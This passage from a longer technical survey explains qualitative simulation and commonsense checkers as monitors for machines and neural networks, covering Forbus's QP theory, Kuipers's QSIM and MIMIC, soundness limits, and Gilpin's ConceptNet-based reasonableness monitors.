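Heat flow from the burner is then the only active process. Its influence on the water's heat is positive, so the temperature has to be rising. The reported temperature is falling, so the checker flags the report. It can also print the reason, which is that no active process could cool the water. An engineer knows to check whether the burner is really on, whether the thermometer works and whether the list of processes is complete.

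The flag might well be a false alarm. If somebody turns the burner from high to low, the water can cool from 95 to 80 degrees Celsius even though the burner is still hotter than the water and heating it. This happens because the pan loses heat to the air faster than the burner supplies it. The checker's model leaves out this loss, as Forbus's model of the can did.

Adding heat loss to the model removes the false alarm but weakens the check, as adding friction did with de Kleer's track. If the thermometer fails and shows a falling temperature while the flame is on full, the checker no longer flags the reading.

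A report that the temperature is steady needs different treatment, because a large pot warms slowly and a thermometer may show no change for several seconds. Forbus's MIT thesis (1984), also called *Qualitative Process Theory*, gives each instrument a smallest difference that it can detect. A reading of no change can then mean that the quantity is constant, changing too slowly for the instrument to detect, or fluctuating too fast. A checker that accepted only the first explanation would wrongly flag many slow changes.

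### When influences oppose each other

Now suppose the same invented robot looks after a kitchen sink with both the tap and the drain open. The tap has a positive influence on the amount of water and the drain has a negative one. The checker adds their signs with this table, in which the rows stand for one influence and the columns for the other:

| | − | 0 | + |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−** | − | − | ? |
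| **0** | − | 0 | + |
| **+** | ? | + | + |

The question mark means that the amount rises or falls depending on which influence is larger, and stays constant if the two are equal. As in the resistor example, the checker then has to accept any change. If the tap supplies 6 litres a minute and the drain removes 5, the sink gains a litre every minute, but a report that it is emptying passes the check.

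A single comparison resolves the ambiguity. If the inflow is known to be larger than the outflow, the level must rise, and the checker flags the false report. That comparison needs a source, such as a flow meter or a rule about this particular sink. Conflicting qualitative proportionalities are harder to resolve because the program lacks the function that combines them. Forbus therefore needed a separate fact about steam to determine which way the pressure changes.

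How often a checker will meet such conflicts depends on the system. *QPE*, Forbus's description of a later program for the theory, gives the example of a container with a pipe on each side. Each pipe can carry water in, carry it out or have no flow, which gives nine combinations. Seven of them determine whether the amount of water rises, falls or stays the same. In the other two, water enters through one pipe and leaves through the other, as it normally does in a tank in the middle of a working plant, and the amount may change in any of the three ways.

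### Interpreting measurements

The theory can also be used to work backwards from observed changes to the processes that might explain them. Forbus's thesis describes GIZMO, the first program to use the theory, and tests it on three containers of water, F, G and H. A pipe connects F to G and another connects G to H. The only possible processes are flows through the pipes, so the nine combinations from the previous example apply again.

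Suppose someone sees the level in G falling. GIZMO tries each combination and rejects those that could not cause this. It rules out the case with no flow, since the level would then be steady, and three in which water only enters G. Five explanations remain. For instance, water might be flowing from G into both neighbours, or from F through G to H with more leaving G than entering it.

Observing that F is also falling rules out every possibility except flow from F through G to H. GIZMO then predicts that the level in H is rising, which someone can check.

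The same search works as a plausibility check. Suppose all three levels are reported to be falling. F and H can lose water only to G, so water must be flowing from both into G, and the level in G would have to rise. No combination of flows fits the three reports, so at least one reading or one of the program's assumptions is wrong.

Forbus proposed that the program first re-examine any facts it used to shorten the search, then the measurements, then the assumption that its list of relevant objects is complete, and last its list of processes. If container F has a crack in its base, a program following this order will re-examine the gauge readings before it considers a leak. Forbus did not regard the order as fixed, and thought that people trust direct observation over theory in unfamiliar situations.

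The same reasoning could test what human operators believe. Forbus suggested a program called a hypothesizer, which would compare an operator's theory of what is happening in a plant with the instrument readings and point out inconsistencies or other explanations. For example, Forbus thought the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station might not have happened if the operators had considered that high pressure in the reactor could mean there was too little cooling water, which was boiling, rather than too much. Forbus proposed the program as future work and did not test it, but the idea shows that a checker can be useful even when it cannot settle which explanation is right.

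### Why a missing process looks impossible

The flag on the cooling water depended on the assumption that the checker's model included every process affecting the water's heat. If there are other influences, a positive influence on the heat does not show that the heat is rising. A checker that allowed for unknown processes could never flag a change, because an unknown process might always be strong enough to reverse the effect of the known ones.

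Forbus therefore had the program make a closed-world assumption, which is that its knowledge covers every kind of process that can occur and every object that could take part in one. QPE, the later program, applies this assumption by keeping a table for each quantity. Forbus explains that the table lists the possible influences on that quantity and the conditions under which each one acts, and that the program treats any influence outside the table as nonexistent.

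If the modeller forgets a real process, its effect is missing from the sum. For example, a checker might model boiling and liquid flow but not evaporation. When a glass of water sits on a shelf for several days, the level drops, even though the water never boils and nobody pours it out. No process in the checker's list affects the amount, so the sole mechanism assumption implies that the amount is constant, and the checker flags a correct report of the drop as physically impossible.

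The checker cannot distinguish this case from a broken sensor, because in both the reported change has no known cause. A message such as "no known process explains this" would be more accurate than "impossible".

The assumption also makes ordinary predictions less secure than they look. Forbus gives the example of a boulder, which anyone would expect to find in the same place 50 years later, until they learned that there was dynamite underneath. The first prediction depended on the unstated condition that nothing nearby could move the boulder.

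In a household, the theory's biggest gap is probably its handling of people's actions. Forbus's 1993 restatement of the sole mechanism assumption excluded the actions of agents. Tipping cold water into the pan is therefore not a physical process in the theory's sense, and someone has to specify in the program that liquid is now flowing in, usually by changing a precondition. If the robot's camera misses the person, the water appears to cool without a cause.

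A designer could suspend the closed-world assumption whenever a person is within reach of the pan. This would prevent many false alarms, but the checker could not flag anything about the pan until the person left.

### GIZMO and QPE

GIZMO consisted of more than 1,300 Lisp functions, but it did not cover the whole theory. In his thesis, Forbus calls GIZMO's models of fluids and motion quite crude. The program also lacked the notation for sudden events that he had used to describe the can's explosion. In the 1984 journal paper, he warns readers not to take its examples as the output of a running program, so the theory's most famous result was a derivation on paper.

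GIZMO was also very slow. It took over an hour and 45 minutes to generate a graph of 12 states, partly because it repeated the same reasoning for every state. If a particular flow raises the level of a tank, that conclusion holds in every state where the flow is the only influence, but GIZMO derived it again each time.

QPE, short for Qualitative Process Engine, avoids this repetition. It stores each conclusion once, with the assumptions it depends on, and reuses it wherever those assumptions hold. Forbus compared the two programs on the same computer. For a boiling example, GIZMO took 210 seconds to produce 6 states, and QPE took 43 seconds to produce 19. Over several examples, QPE was about 13 times faster per state. It also had only about 5,000 lines of code, compared with GIZMO's 15,000.

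QPE produced more states than GIZMO because it listed every state the system could be in, while GIZMO listed only those that could follow from one starting state. A monitor needs the full list because somebody may switch the monitor on when the machine is already running. For simplicity, QPE's published boiling model left out the possibility that the can bursts, so a checker using that model would have flagged a report of a real explosion.

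QPE's speed depended heavily on how much detail the user wanted. The program could try to settle opposing influences by considering every possible comparison of their rates. For the three containers, this added 12 states to the original 32 but increased the running time from 148 to 703 seconds. On a problem with four objects exchanging heat, the program ran for hours and had produced more than 5,200 states when it was stopped.

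These running times are less of a problem if a developer generates the graph in advance, because the monitor then only has to look up states. The size of the graph is a more lasting obstacle. By 1996, Forbus had reported that the graph often grows exponentially with the size of the system, so programs rarely generate it in full. The figures for GIZMO and QPE cover only running times and numbers of states, not rates of misses or false alarms, so they give little idea of how well either program would monitor a real machine.

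### Twelve years later

In the 1993 retrospective, Forbus saw the theory's main contribution as organising knowledge around physical processes, as people seem to do when they explain how a steam plant works. He also counted it as a contribution that modellers could write partial facts separately and let a program combine them. For example, one person could write a rule that a longer pipe offers more resistance, and another could later add a rule that a wider pipe offers less. The theory was also the first of its kind to state explicitly when each piece of knowledge applies, so that a program could build the model of a particular machine from a general library.

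The theory still lacked useful applications. STEAMER, the project that prompted it, got most of its power from a graphical display connected to an ordinary numerical simulation. Forbus wrote that the group needed ten years of basic research before it thought it had enough ideas and technology to try building useful applications again. By then the group was working on monitoring, engineering analysis and teaching software, and was adding the theory to Cyc. It had also begun to build what Forbus thought STEAMER should have been, a numerical simulation with a built-in qualitative model that could explain the plant's behaviour.

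## Qualitative simulation as a monitor for physical plant

A power station or a chemical works is in some ways easier to check than a kitchen. Engineers know its parts and can write down how they should behave, and nobody makes unannounced changes to it. But the plant runs continuously, its temperatures and levels keep changing, and sensors measure only a few of them. In the 1980s Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, developed a simulation algorithm for such systems and proved that it never leaves out a behaviour the real system could show. He and Daniel Dvorak of AT&T Bell Laboratories then used it to build a monitor.

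### QSIM

Kuipers (1986), in *Qualitative Simulation*, presented the algorithm, QSIM. Its input is a qualitative differential equation, which keeps the relations between quantities in an ordinary differential equation but drops the numbers. It can specify that one quantity is the rate of change of another, that two quantities add up to a third, or that one rises whenever another does, without giving the exact curve that relates them. One qualitative equation therefore covers infinitely many ordinary ones, so a single model of a water tank can serve for tanks of many sizes and shapes.

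QSIM describes each quantity by whether it is increasing, steady or decreasing, and by its position among the landmarks, Kuipers's term for the values in its quantity space. The temperature of warming water might be "between 32°F and 212°F, increasing". QSIM can also add landmarks as it runs. When a thrown ball stops rising, its greatest height becomes a new landmark, so the program can later check whether another throw went higher.

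From each state, QSIM generates every change that continuity allows and then deletes the combinations that break a constraint. Kuipers's example is a ball on its way up. Velocity is the rate of change of height, acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, and gravity keeps the acceleration constant and negative. Leaving aside infinite heights, the height has two possible next values and the velocity has four, which makes eight combinations:

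| Velocity | Height still rising | Height steady at a new maximum |
|---|---|---|
| positive and falling | allowed, but nothing has changed | excluded, because the ball is still moving up |
| zero and falling | excluded, because a rising ball has positive velocity | allowed |
| zero and steady | excluded | excluded, because gravity keeps changing the velocity |
| positive and steady | excluded, because gravity keeps changing the velocity | excluded |

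QSIM drops the combination in which nothing has changed, so the only successor is a ball at its highest point with its velocity passing through zero. If a vision network reported a ball hanging motionless in mid-air, a checker with this model would flag the report because the model permits no combination in which the velocity is zero and steady.

Each quantity has at most four possible changes, so a model with 16 quantities could have about 4.3 billion combinations of changes. QSIM avoids listing them all by testing small groups of changes against one constraint at a time, then discarding groups that conflict with neighbouring constraints. Kuipers ran a physiological model with 16 quantities and 14 constraints in about one second on a 1980s workstation.

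### MIMIC and the water heater

Plant alarms typically go off when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. A nuclear power station can have more than a thousand of them, and hundreds may sound within a minute when a reactor loses coolant. In *Model-Based Monitoring of Dynamic Systems*, Dvorak and Kuipers (1989) proposed running a model in step with the machine instead. Their program, MIMIC, compares each new set of readings with the model's current state and, if they don't match, with the states that could follow. If none of these fits, MIMIC discards the model and looks for models of a faulty machine that do fit. It generates only the states near the current one, so it avoids building the huge graphs that slowed Forbus's programs.

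The demonstration used a numerical simulation of an electric water heater with an upper and a lower heating element, both controlled by one thermostat. The simulation supplied all of MIMIC's readings: the water temperature, the flow of cold water into the tank, and whether the elements had power. The lower element had burnt out before the test began.

| Moment | Time (min) | Flow (l/min) | Temperature (°C) | Power | Models that fit |
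|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 64.9 | off | healthy |
| 1 | 1.0 | 30 | 64.9 | off | healthy |
| 2 | 2.0 | 30 | 61.4 | off | healthy |
| 3 | 2.4 | 30 | 58.9 | on | healthy |
| 4 | 2.7 | 30 | 57.1 | on | upper dead, lower dead, both dead |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0 | 55.9 | on | upper dead, lower dead, both dead |
| 6 | 13.0 | 0 | 60.0 | on | lower dead |
| 7 | 27.7 | 0 | 66.0 | off | lower dead |

At moment 1 somebody starts to fill a bath, and cold water enters the tank. The model cannot predict when someone will run a bath, so MIMIC takes the flow as given and restarts the healthy model from the new readings. The temperature drops, as expected. The fault has no effect until moment 3, because a burnt-out element and a healthy one behave identically while the power is off.

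The thermostat then switches the elements on, but the temperature keeps falling. This could easily happen in a healthy heater while a bath is filling, because the incoming water can cool the tank faster than the elements heat it. As with the tap and the drain in the kitchen sink, signs alone don't show which influence is stronger. MIMIC raised the alarm at moment 4 only because its model also contained numerical ranges for quantities such as the heating rate and the temperature of the incoming water. Given those ranges, the temperature was falling too fast. It had dropped by about 6.3 degrees a minute just before the elements came on, and it was still dropping by 6.0 degrees a minute afterwards.

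MIMIC now had three possible explanations and needed more readings to choose between them. When the bath was full and the flow stopped, the water began to warm, which ruled out the explanation that two elements were dead. By moment 6 the water had reached 60.0 degrees, above the range predicted for a dead upper element, which left only the correct diagnosis. The alarm had come 18 seconds after the elements switched on, and the diagnosis took another ten minutes.

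A purely qualitative monitor would not have raised an alarm at moment 4. It probably would not have raised one during the rest of the test either, because the later readings show the water warming while the power is on and nobody is using any, as it would in a working heater. Signs alone were enough only to rule out two dead elements.

The test covered one fault on one simulated appliance, and to keep the example simple, MIMIC considered only dead elements as possible faults. Dvorak and Kuipers say that MIMIC commonly produces false positives, by which they mean wrong explanations that remain on the list after an alarm. They give no rate for alarms on a healthy heater. If the true fault is missing from the program's list, MIMIC may end up with no model. It then alerts the operator to abnormal behavior that it cannot explain, which is still useful.

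Dvorak and Kuipers (1991), in *Process Monitoring and Diagnosis*, described a revised version that finds suspects by tracing back from an unexpected reading to every part that could have influenced it. It treats a thermometer as a suspect like any other part, so it needs no special rules for broken sensors. They also reported that Herbert Kay used the approach on vacuum pumps for making semiconductors, and that it detected faults early in the pumping. A precise numerical model is hard to write for these pumps because no practical theory describes how gases cling to the chamber walls.

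### The water tank of 2025

No two buildings' heating systems are alike, so a learned monitor has to be retrained or adapted for each building, and a numerical simulation needs new parameters each time. The physical principles are the same everywhere, though, so in 2025 Das, Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa returned to QSIM in *Using Qualitative Simulation Models for Monitoring and Diagnosis*, hoping that a model without numbers could be reused.

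The example is a tank that fills through a valve. When the water reaches its maximum level, a level sensor comes on and the valve closes. An overflow pipe sits higher up, with a second sensor that comes on if water runs through the pipe. The model has four landmarks for the level (zero, medium, almost maximum and maximum) and rules for the level sensor, which must be off up to "almost maximum" and on at "maximum".

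To compare the tank with the model, the program translates each measurement into a landmark or the gap between two landmarks. It ignores the direction of change, which noise makes unreliable, and merges consecutive states that are the same. Ten minutes at one level thus count as a single state. Das and colleagues then define conformance. If *r* is the recorded behaviour, *B* the set of behaviours that the simulator predicts, and min the operation that merges repeated states, then

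*r* conforms ⇔ there is a *b* in *B* with min(*r*) = min(*b*)

The recording has to match one prediction exactly, from beginning to end. Because every recording is finite, a bounded version of this test compares only the first *m* states. A monitor using the bounded version cannot detect a fault that appears after those states.

They tested the idea on a simulated tank that normally filled in just under 400 seconds, with five faults that each began at 200 seconds:

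| Fault | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor stuck off | the valve never closes, and the overflow sensor comes on although the level sensor has not | detected |
| Level sensor stuck on | the valve closes early, with the sensor on below the maximum level | detected |
| Valve stuck closed | the water stops partway and neither sensor comes on | missed |
| Valve stuck open | the level sensor comes on, but the water rises to the overflow | detected |
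| Valve stuck half open | water keeps flowing in, and both sensors come on | detected |

The second and third faults both stop the water rising at 200 seconds. The monitor catches the stuck sensor, whose reading contradicts the level, but misses the stuck valve, which leaves the tank in a state that healthy tanks also pass through. After merging, a tank that has stopped for good looks the same as one that has paused.

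Das and colleagues suggest that the direction of change might have exposed the stuck valve. That would help only if the model ruled out a steady level below the maximum. Their model allows the inflow to be set from outside, so a pause may be legitimate. A time limit would be more reliable. If healthy tanks fill within 400 seconds, a monitor could flag any tank that isn't full after 500. But a larger tank would need a different limit, and the reason for using a qualitative model was to avoid such numbers. Without a time limit, the monitor would also miss a half-blocked pipe that doubles the filling time, because the water still passes every landmark in the right order.

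Sampling caused a different error. Like the camera watching the sliding block, the sensor can miss a state that lasts only an instant, such as the moment when the rising water passes the medium level. The recording then lacks a state that the prediction includes, so the monitor raises a false alarm. Das and colleagues fixed this by estimating an extra value halfway between each pair of measurements. This was enough for their tank, but a halfway value can also miss a landmark if the water rises quickly or the landmarks are close together. MIMIC instead searches a few steps ahead in the model for a state that fits. Either method can hide a fault, because a faulty sensor whose reading jumps may look like one that missed a few states.

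With the extra values, every recording of the healthy tank matched a predicted behaviour. Das and colleagues do not say how many recordings they made, so the result gives no useful estimate of the false alarm rate.

This monitoring does not depend on what controls the valve. *Qualitative Monitoring of the Consequences of AI Solutions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tappe, Kelm and colleagues, 2023) proposed applying it to learned controllers, whose workings are hard to inspect. Suppose a neural network operated the valve of this tank. If it left the valve open when the tank was full, the recording would look like the one for a valve stuck open, and the monitor would flag it. If it shut the valve at the halfway mark and never opened it again, the monitor would miss the error. The monitor would have an advantage over Gilpin's mailbox checker, whose only input was the vision network's output, because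 it could use the tank's own sensors. The overflow sensor would work even if the network and the monitor both relied on a faulty level sensor.

### What the guarantee is worth

A qualitative simulator is sound if its predictions include every behaviour that a real system fitting the model could show. Kuipers proved in the 1986 paper that QSIM is sound. The algorithm begins with all the changes that continuity allows and deletes only those that contradict a constraint. A real behaviour contradicts no constraint, so the algorithm never deletes it.

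If the simulator is sound, the monitor raises no false alarms. Let *R* be the set of behaviours that healthy systems fitting the model can show, and *P* the set that the simulator predicts. Soundness means that *R* lies inside *P*. The monitor flags an observation only if it is outside *P*, so it never flags a healthy machine that fits the model.

This would be a valuable property in a monitor, because even a very low false alarm rate is a serious problem when errors are rare. But the proof covers only the simulator. Avoiding false alarms also requires a correct model of the healthy machine, accurate sensors, and a program that translates their readings into the right states. The false alarm about the skipped landmark occurred despite a sound simulator and a correct model, because the translation was incomplete. Kuipers (2001) points out in *Qualitative Simulation*, an encyclopedia article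 with the same title as his original paper, that every model contains a closed-world assumption. A forgotten process therefore causes false alarms, as it did with the evaporating glass of water. An engineer who sees a flag can be certain that something is wrong, but the fault may be in the model rather than the machine.

A sound monitor can still miss faults. It misses a fault whenever the faulty behaviour is in *P*, which can happen for two reasons. First, the model may be too general. A heater with one dead element behaves much like a healthy heater with weaker elements, and a model without numbers covers both. Second, *P* may contain spurious behaviours, which no system fitting the model could show, and the monitor misses any fault that looks like one of them.

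Kuipers calls spurious behaviours "false positives" because the simulator predicts something that cannot happen. In a monitor, they cause misses rather than false alarms, since the monitor accepts any behaviour the simulator predicts.

### Spurious behaviours

Kuipers's example is a weight on a spring, sliding back and forth without friction. Let *x* be its distance from the resting position, *v* its velocity and *a* its acceleration. The spring pulls the weight back harder the further it moves, so *a* = −*f*(*x*), where *f* is some increasing function that is zero at the resting position. Taking the mass as 1, the total energy is

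*E* = ½*v*² + *F*(*x*)

where *F* is the energy stored in the spring and has *f* as its derivative. The rate of change of *E* is *va* + *f*(*x*)*v*, which is zero because *a* = −*f*(*x*). The energy never changes, so the weight must pass the resting position at the same speed in every cycle.

QSIM predicts this steady motion, but it also predicts swings that grow and swings that die away. As the weight completes its first cycle, its position approaches zero and its velocity approaches its starting value. The velocity may reach that value when the position reaches zero, before then, or not at all. QSIM derives each state from a rough description of the previous one, and that description doesn't determine which of these happens. The same three possibilities recur in later cycles, so QSIM even predicts a weight that swings less in one cycle and more in the next.

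A monitor with this model might be watching a part that is supposed to swing freely when a bearing begins to rub and the swings get smaller. The model contains no friction, so the monitor should flag the change, but it accepts the shrinking swings because they are among its predictions. Dvorak and Kuipers acknowledged in their 1991 article that a real fault could go undetected if its behaviour matched a spurious one.

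If the modeller adds conservation of energy as a constraint on the spring, QSIM predicts only the steady motion. Researchers later built a filter that derives such energy constraints from the model automatically. Yılmaz and Say (2006), in *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation*, list several other kinds of spurious behaviour discovered over the years. For example, early simulators accepted that *A* + *Z* = *A* could hold when *Z* was not zero. Each discovery led to a fix, because a proof that a behaviour is impossible can be used to build a filter that removes it.

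### Why some of them cannot be removed

In 2003 Cem Say and Levent Akın of Boğaziçi University in Istanbul proved that no simulator can be both sound and complete for models written in QSIM's language. A complete simulator would predict only behaviours that could really happen. Before the proof, it had seemed possible that enough filters would eventually remove every spurious behaviour.

No qualitative simulator can be both sound and complete, because such a simulator could solve David Hilbert's tenth problem. The problem, published in 1900, asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists.

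The version of the argument in Yılmaz and Say needs fewer ingredients than the original. Take the equation *x*² = 2. (With only one unknown it is easy to solve by other means, but it shows how the construction works.) The modeller writes a qualitative model with a constant quantity *X* and the constraint that *X* times *X* is 2. The model also needs to contain a test of whether *X* is a whole number, and sine waves provide one:

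- One quantity, *Y*, follows the curve sin *t*, and another, *Y*₁, follows sin(*Xt*). QSIM's constraints for multiplication, addition and rates of change are enough to define both curves.
- *Y* first returns to zero at time π. At that moment *Y*₁ is also zero if *X* is a whole number, and otherwise it is not.
- A further quantity *F* has to satisfy *F* × *Y* = *Y*₁², and the model forbids *F* to become infinite.

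If *X* is a whole number, *F* stays finite and the model has a consistent behaviour. But here *X* is the square root of 2, so *Y*₁² is about 0.93 when *Y* reaches zero. *F* would then have to be infinite, which makes the model inconsistent.

The construction also works with several unknowns, provided that none of them is zero, and equations with zeros can be handled separately. The model has a consistent behaviour exactly when the equation has a solution. A sound and complete simulator would therefore print a behaviour if the equation had a solution and report a contradiction if it did not. This would solve Hilbert's problem, which is impossible. A sound simulator has to keep every behaviour it cannot refute, so for some models its predictions will include spurious ones.

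Yılmaz and Say then looked for a simpler modelling language that would avoid the problem, but found that even very limited languages have it. If a model can switch between sets of constraints, as when a valve opens or a tank overflows, addition and constant quantities are enough to make a sound and complete simulator impossible. Without switching, the same result holds if the language also includes multiplication and rates of change. The proofs also cover simulators that work with numerical ranges, because these accept all purely qualitative models too.

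Taşdemir and Say, in *Provably Spurious Qualitative Simulation Predictions That Just Won't Go Away*, showed that no sound simulator can remove every provably spurious behaviour if it must also answer in finite time and cannot retract what it has printed. For any such simulator *Q*, they construct a model that contains a simulation of *Q* examining that same model. If *Q* rejects the model, the model runs to a normal end, so *Q* has rejected something possible and is not sound. *Q* must therefore accept the model, but then the model runs into a contradiction, so *Q* has predicted something impossible. Many other simulators could easily reject this model, so in principle two different simulators can each catch something that the other has to let through.

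These results probably matter little to a plant engineer. Engineers don't monitor boilers with models that encode Hilbert's tenth problem, and Yılmaz and Say write that people with such precise models would not use a qualitative simulator. They add that the spurious behaviours that annoy users in practice are the ones better filters could remove. For a monitor, the generality of the model probably causes more misses than either kind of spurious behaviour. Even a perfect simulator would have accepted the falling temperature in the water heater, because some healthy heater could have produced it.

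### Adding numbers

Semi-quantitative simulation makes the model less general and removes some of the spurious behaviours. The modeller gives lower and upper bounds for each landmark that can be measured or estimated, and two curves that enclose each uncertain relation. The simulator then deletes any behaviour inconsistent with these bounds.

Kuipers's 2001 article describes a tank with a steady inflow and an open drain, whose outflow increases with the amount of water in the tank. Without numbers, QSIM predicts that the water may settle below the brim, settle exactly at the brim, or overflow. If the inflow is between 4 and 8 units, the outflow must also be between 4 and 8 once the level settles, because the two are then equal. Given the two curves that bound the drain's outflow, the tank then contains between 5.15 and 56.7 units. If the tank's capacity is between 80 and 100, the water can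 neither settle at the brim nor overflow. With these limits, a monitor would flag an overflow that it would otherwise accept.

The simulator is sound, and the monitor is guaranteed not to raise false alarms, only while the true values lie within the limits. Suppose an engineer measures the cold water supply in summer and enters a range of 12 to 18 degrees for the water heater. In January the supply is at 6 degrees, a bath cools the tank faster than the model allows, and the monitor reports a fault in a healthy heater. Wider limits prevent this but make the monitor miss more faults, so the engineer can trade misses for false alarms by adjusting the limits, without rewriting the rules.

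Noise makes the choice harder. Rinner and Kuipers, in *Monitoring Piecewise Continuous Behaviors by Refining Trackers and their Models*, extended MIMIC to noisy measurements and to machines that switch between modes. Their simulated test had two tanks, one draining into the other, with an inflow that increased at an unknown time. The measurements ruled out eight of the simulator's nine predicted behaviours and narrowed down when the inflow increased. Before any measurements, the program could place the increase only after time 1.68. With one sensor, on the lower tank, it placed the increase between 2.70 and 4.20, and with four sensors between 3.78 and 4.14. When the variance of the noise doubled, the four-sensor range became about three and a half times as wide, from 2.98 to 4.25, and a monitor with such loose predictions will miss small faults.

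To separate the signal from the noise, the program used a small neural network that estimates an upper and a lower curve around the measurements. Rinner and Kuipers set it to a certainty of 95%, so the true signal can occasionally fall outside the curves, and the program may then reject a correct model. On noisy data the proof no longer rules out false alarms, and their rate has to be measured, as it does for a learned monitor.

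## Judging whether a scene description makes sense

MIMIC and the water tank monitor each depended on a model of one machine. But a car's camera can capture almost anything found on a street, and nobody can write equations for all of it. Between 2018 and 2020, Gilpin instead combined a public database of everyday facts with a few hand-written rules. The resulting programs, which Gilpin called reasonableness monitors, are the most direct attempt so far to put a commonsense checker around a neural network.

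*Reasonableness Monitors* (Gilpin, 2018) starts from the idea that each part of a machine should be able to explain what its neighbours are doing. If a part can't find an explanation, then one of the parts has failed, somebody has tampered with it, or communication between the parts has broken down. Gilpin's monitor accepts only behaviour it can explain, whereas a monitor built on QSIM accepts any behaviour it cannot rule out. As a result, Gilpin's monitor raises false alarms when it lacks a fact, rather than missing faults as a QSIM monitor does when it lacks a constraint.

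### From a sentence to a verdict

The monitor's input is an English sentence of the kind an image-captioning network produces. A standard language toolkit labels each word's part of speech, and a few patterns group the words into phrases. From "a mailbox crosses the street", the program extracts an actor (the mailbox), a verb (crosses) and an object (the street).

English has thousands of verbs, too many to write rules for one by one. Gilpin therefore used conceptual primitives, a short list of basic acts that the AI researcher Roger Schank proposed in the early 1970s to represent meaning independently of any language. Kicking a ball and pushing a pram, for example, both involve PROPEL, applying a force to something. The monitor uses only the physical acts on Schank's list: INGEST, EXPEL, GRASP, PROPEL and MOVE. Schank had separate primitives for moving a part of the body and for going somewhere,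 but Gilpin merged them because the database didn't clearly show which one a verb meant.

The database is ConceptNet, a network of words and phrases joined by labelled links such as "is a". Volunteers entered many of its facts, and the phrasing is loose. For instance, its listed effects of crossing a street include getting to the other side, fear, and a ticket for jaywalking. Gilpin chose anchor words for each primitive, such as "eat" and "drink" for INGEST or "go" for MOVE. To classify a verb, the monitor follows chains of "is a" links to find the nearest anchor word. It uses the same kind of search to sort the actor and the object into broad categories.

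Gilpin's own rules then determine which kinds of thing can take part in which acts. These are the main entries:

| Kind of thing | Can be the actor in | Can be the object of |
|---|---|---|
| person | all five acts | GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL |
| animal | all five acts | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| vehicle | all five acts | MOVE, PROPEL |
| plant | none | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| object | GRASP | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
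| weather | PROPEL | none |

A sentence passes only if its actor and its object both belong to a permitted kind. "A man pushes the wind" fails because the monitor finds no link from wind to any kind of thing a person can push.

The rules are short enough for a careful reader to spot odd results by eye. Taken literally, they allow a mailbox to grab a pedestrian, since an object can be the actor in GRASP. They also forbid anyone to spit out water, since nothing can be the object of EXPEL. An engineer could quickly correct both rules.

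The rule that objects cannot be the actor in MOVE is harder to repair. If a ball rolls into the street and the program classifies "rolls" as MOVE, the monitor will flag the report. Elsewhere in the thesis, Gilpin gives the example of a skateboard moving through a neighbourhood, which suggests that somebody, probably a child, is running after it. A car that ignored flagged reports would miss this kind of warning.

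### The mailbox, the hurricane and the hamburger

In the mailbox sentence, the monitor maps the verb "cross" to MOVE and "mailbox" to "object". The actor in MOVE must be a person, an animal or a vehicle, so the monitor labels the sentence unreasonable. It then fills in an explanation, which for a similar sentence about a laptop was that a laptop "is an object that cannot move on its own".

If the sentence is "a mailbox crossed the street in a hurricane", the program also extracts the phrase "in a hurricane" and stores it as context. Gilpin hard-coded four extreme conditions into the program: hurricanes, tornadoes, earthquakes and floods. When one of them appears, the monitor checks whether an outside force could have caused the movement, and replaces MOVE with PROPEL. Weather can propel objects such as mailboxes, so the monitor now accepts the sentence.

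This is a simple way to handle exceptions, but it only works for those on the list. Trucks are not on it, so the monitor would presumably still flag a mailbox crossing the street on the back of a truck. A second weakness is that the context comes from the same network as the rest of the sentence. If the network wrongly reported a mailbox crossing the street and also mistook water on the lens for a hurricane, the monitor would accept the report. A rain sensor or a weather report would be better evidence, because neither depends on the camera.

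Gilpin also gave the monitor the phrase "a hamburger crossing the street", and the monitor accepted it as plausible. Its explanation began, "A hamburger is an animal that can move on its own." The monitor had followed ConceptNet's links from hamburger to food and from food to animal.

Gilpin describes the judgment as wrong but the reasoning as sound. The reasoning is sound only if "is a" means "every" at each step. Every hamburger is food, but only some food is an animal, so the chain does not show that a hamburger is an animal. ConceptNet does not record whether a link means "every" or "some". Limiting chain length would not help, because the correct chain from poodle to dog to animal is as long as the one from hamburger to food to animal.

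Other databases contain similar links. DICE, another collection of commonsense statements, lists "vehicle" among the parent classes of a mailbox in its entry *be at street*. A monitor that relied on this link would accept a description of a mailbox crossing the street, since vehicles can move. DICE gives each link a weight, which could help to filter out bad ones, but "vehicle" has a weight of 0.52 and the correct class "thing" has 0.54. A threshold that removed the error and kept the correct link would have to fall between those two values.

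### Things the database does not know

The monitor can also fail because ConceptNet has no suitable link. In Gilpin's written description of the method, a sentence counts as unreasonable unless ConceptNet links the actor and the object to a permitted kind. The code printed in the thesis is slightly more lenient, because it classifies a thing as an object when it finds links for the word but none that leads to a known kind.

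The monitor can also wrongly flag something that moves. If ConceptNet lacked a link from "alpaca" to "animal", the program would treat the alpaca as an object. Since objects cannot cross streets by themselves, the monitor would flag a correct report of an alpaca on the road.

The same code has a shortcut with the opposite effect. Before consulting ConceptNet, it checks whether the phrase contains the name of one of the kinds. This saves time with "a small animal", but it also classifies a stuffed animal as an animal, so a report of a stuffed animal walking across the street would pass.

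Treating unsupported reports as unreasonable was a deliberate choice. Gilpin's *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* describes errors as "inexplicable instances" rather than statistical outliers. As with Forbus's closed-world assumption, the monitor cannot distinguish a wrong report from a gap in its knowledge. In *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, Gilpin and Kagal (2019) hoped to catch rare events that are poorly represented in a network's training data. Volunteers are also least likely to have entered such events into a database, so false alarms will probably be most common for the events the monitor was meant to catch.

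The harm this does depends on how the car responds to a flag. If the car slows down, an unknown animal on the road causes only a delay, which may be warranted anyway. But Gilpin's later system, which combined monitors for several subsystems, could discount a vision report that had no commonsense support. If no other sensor had detected the alpaca, discounting the report would be worse than having no monitor.

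The monitor has only two verdicts. A third, "unknown", would distinguish gaps in the database from contradictions. Gilpin thought that reasonableness should be a score and had begun to experiment with measuring the distance between words, but a low score could still come from either a contradiction or a lack of facts.

### One hundred sentences

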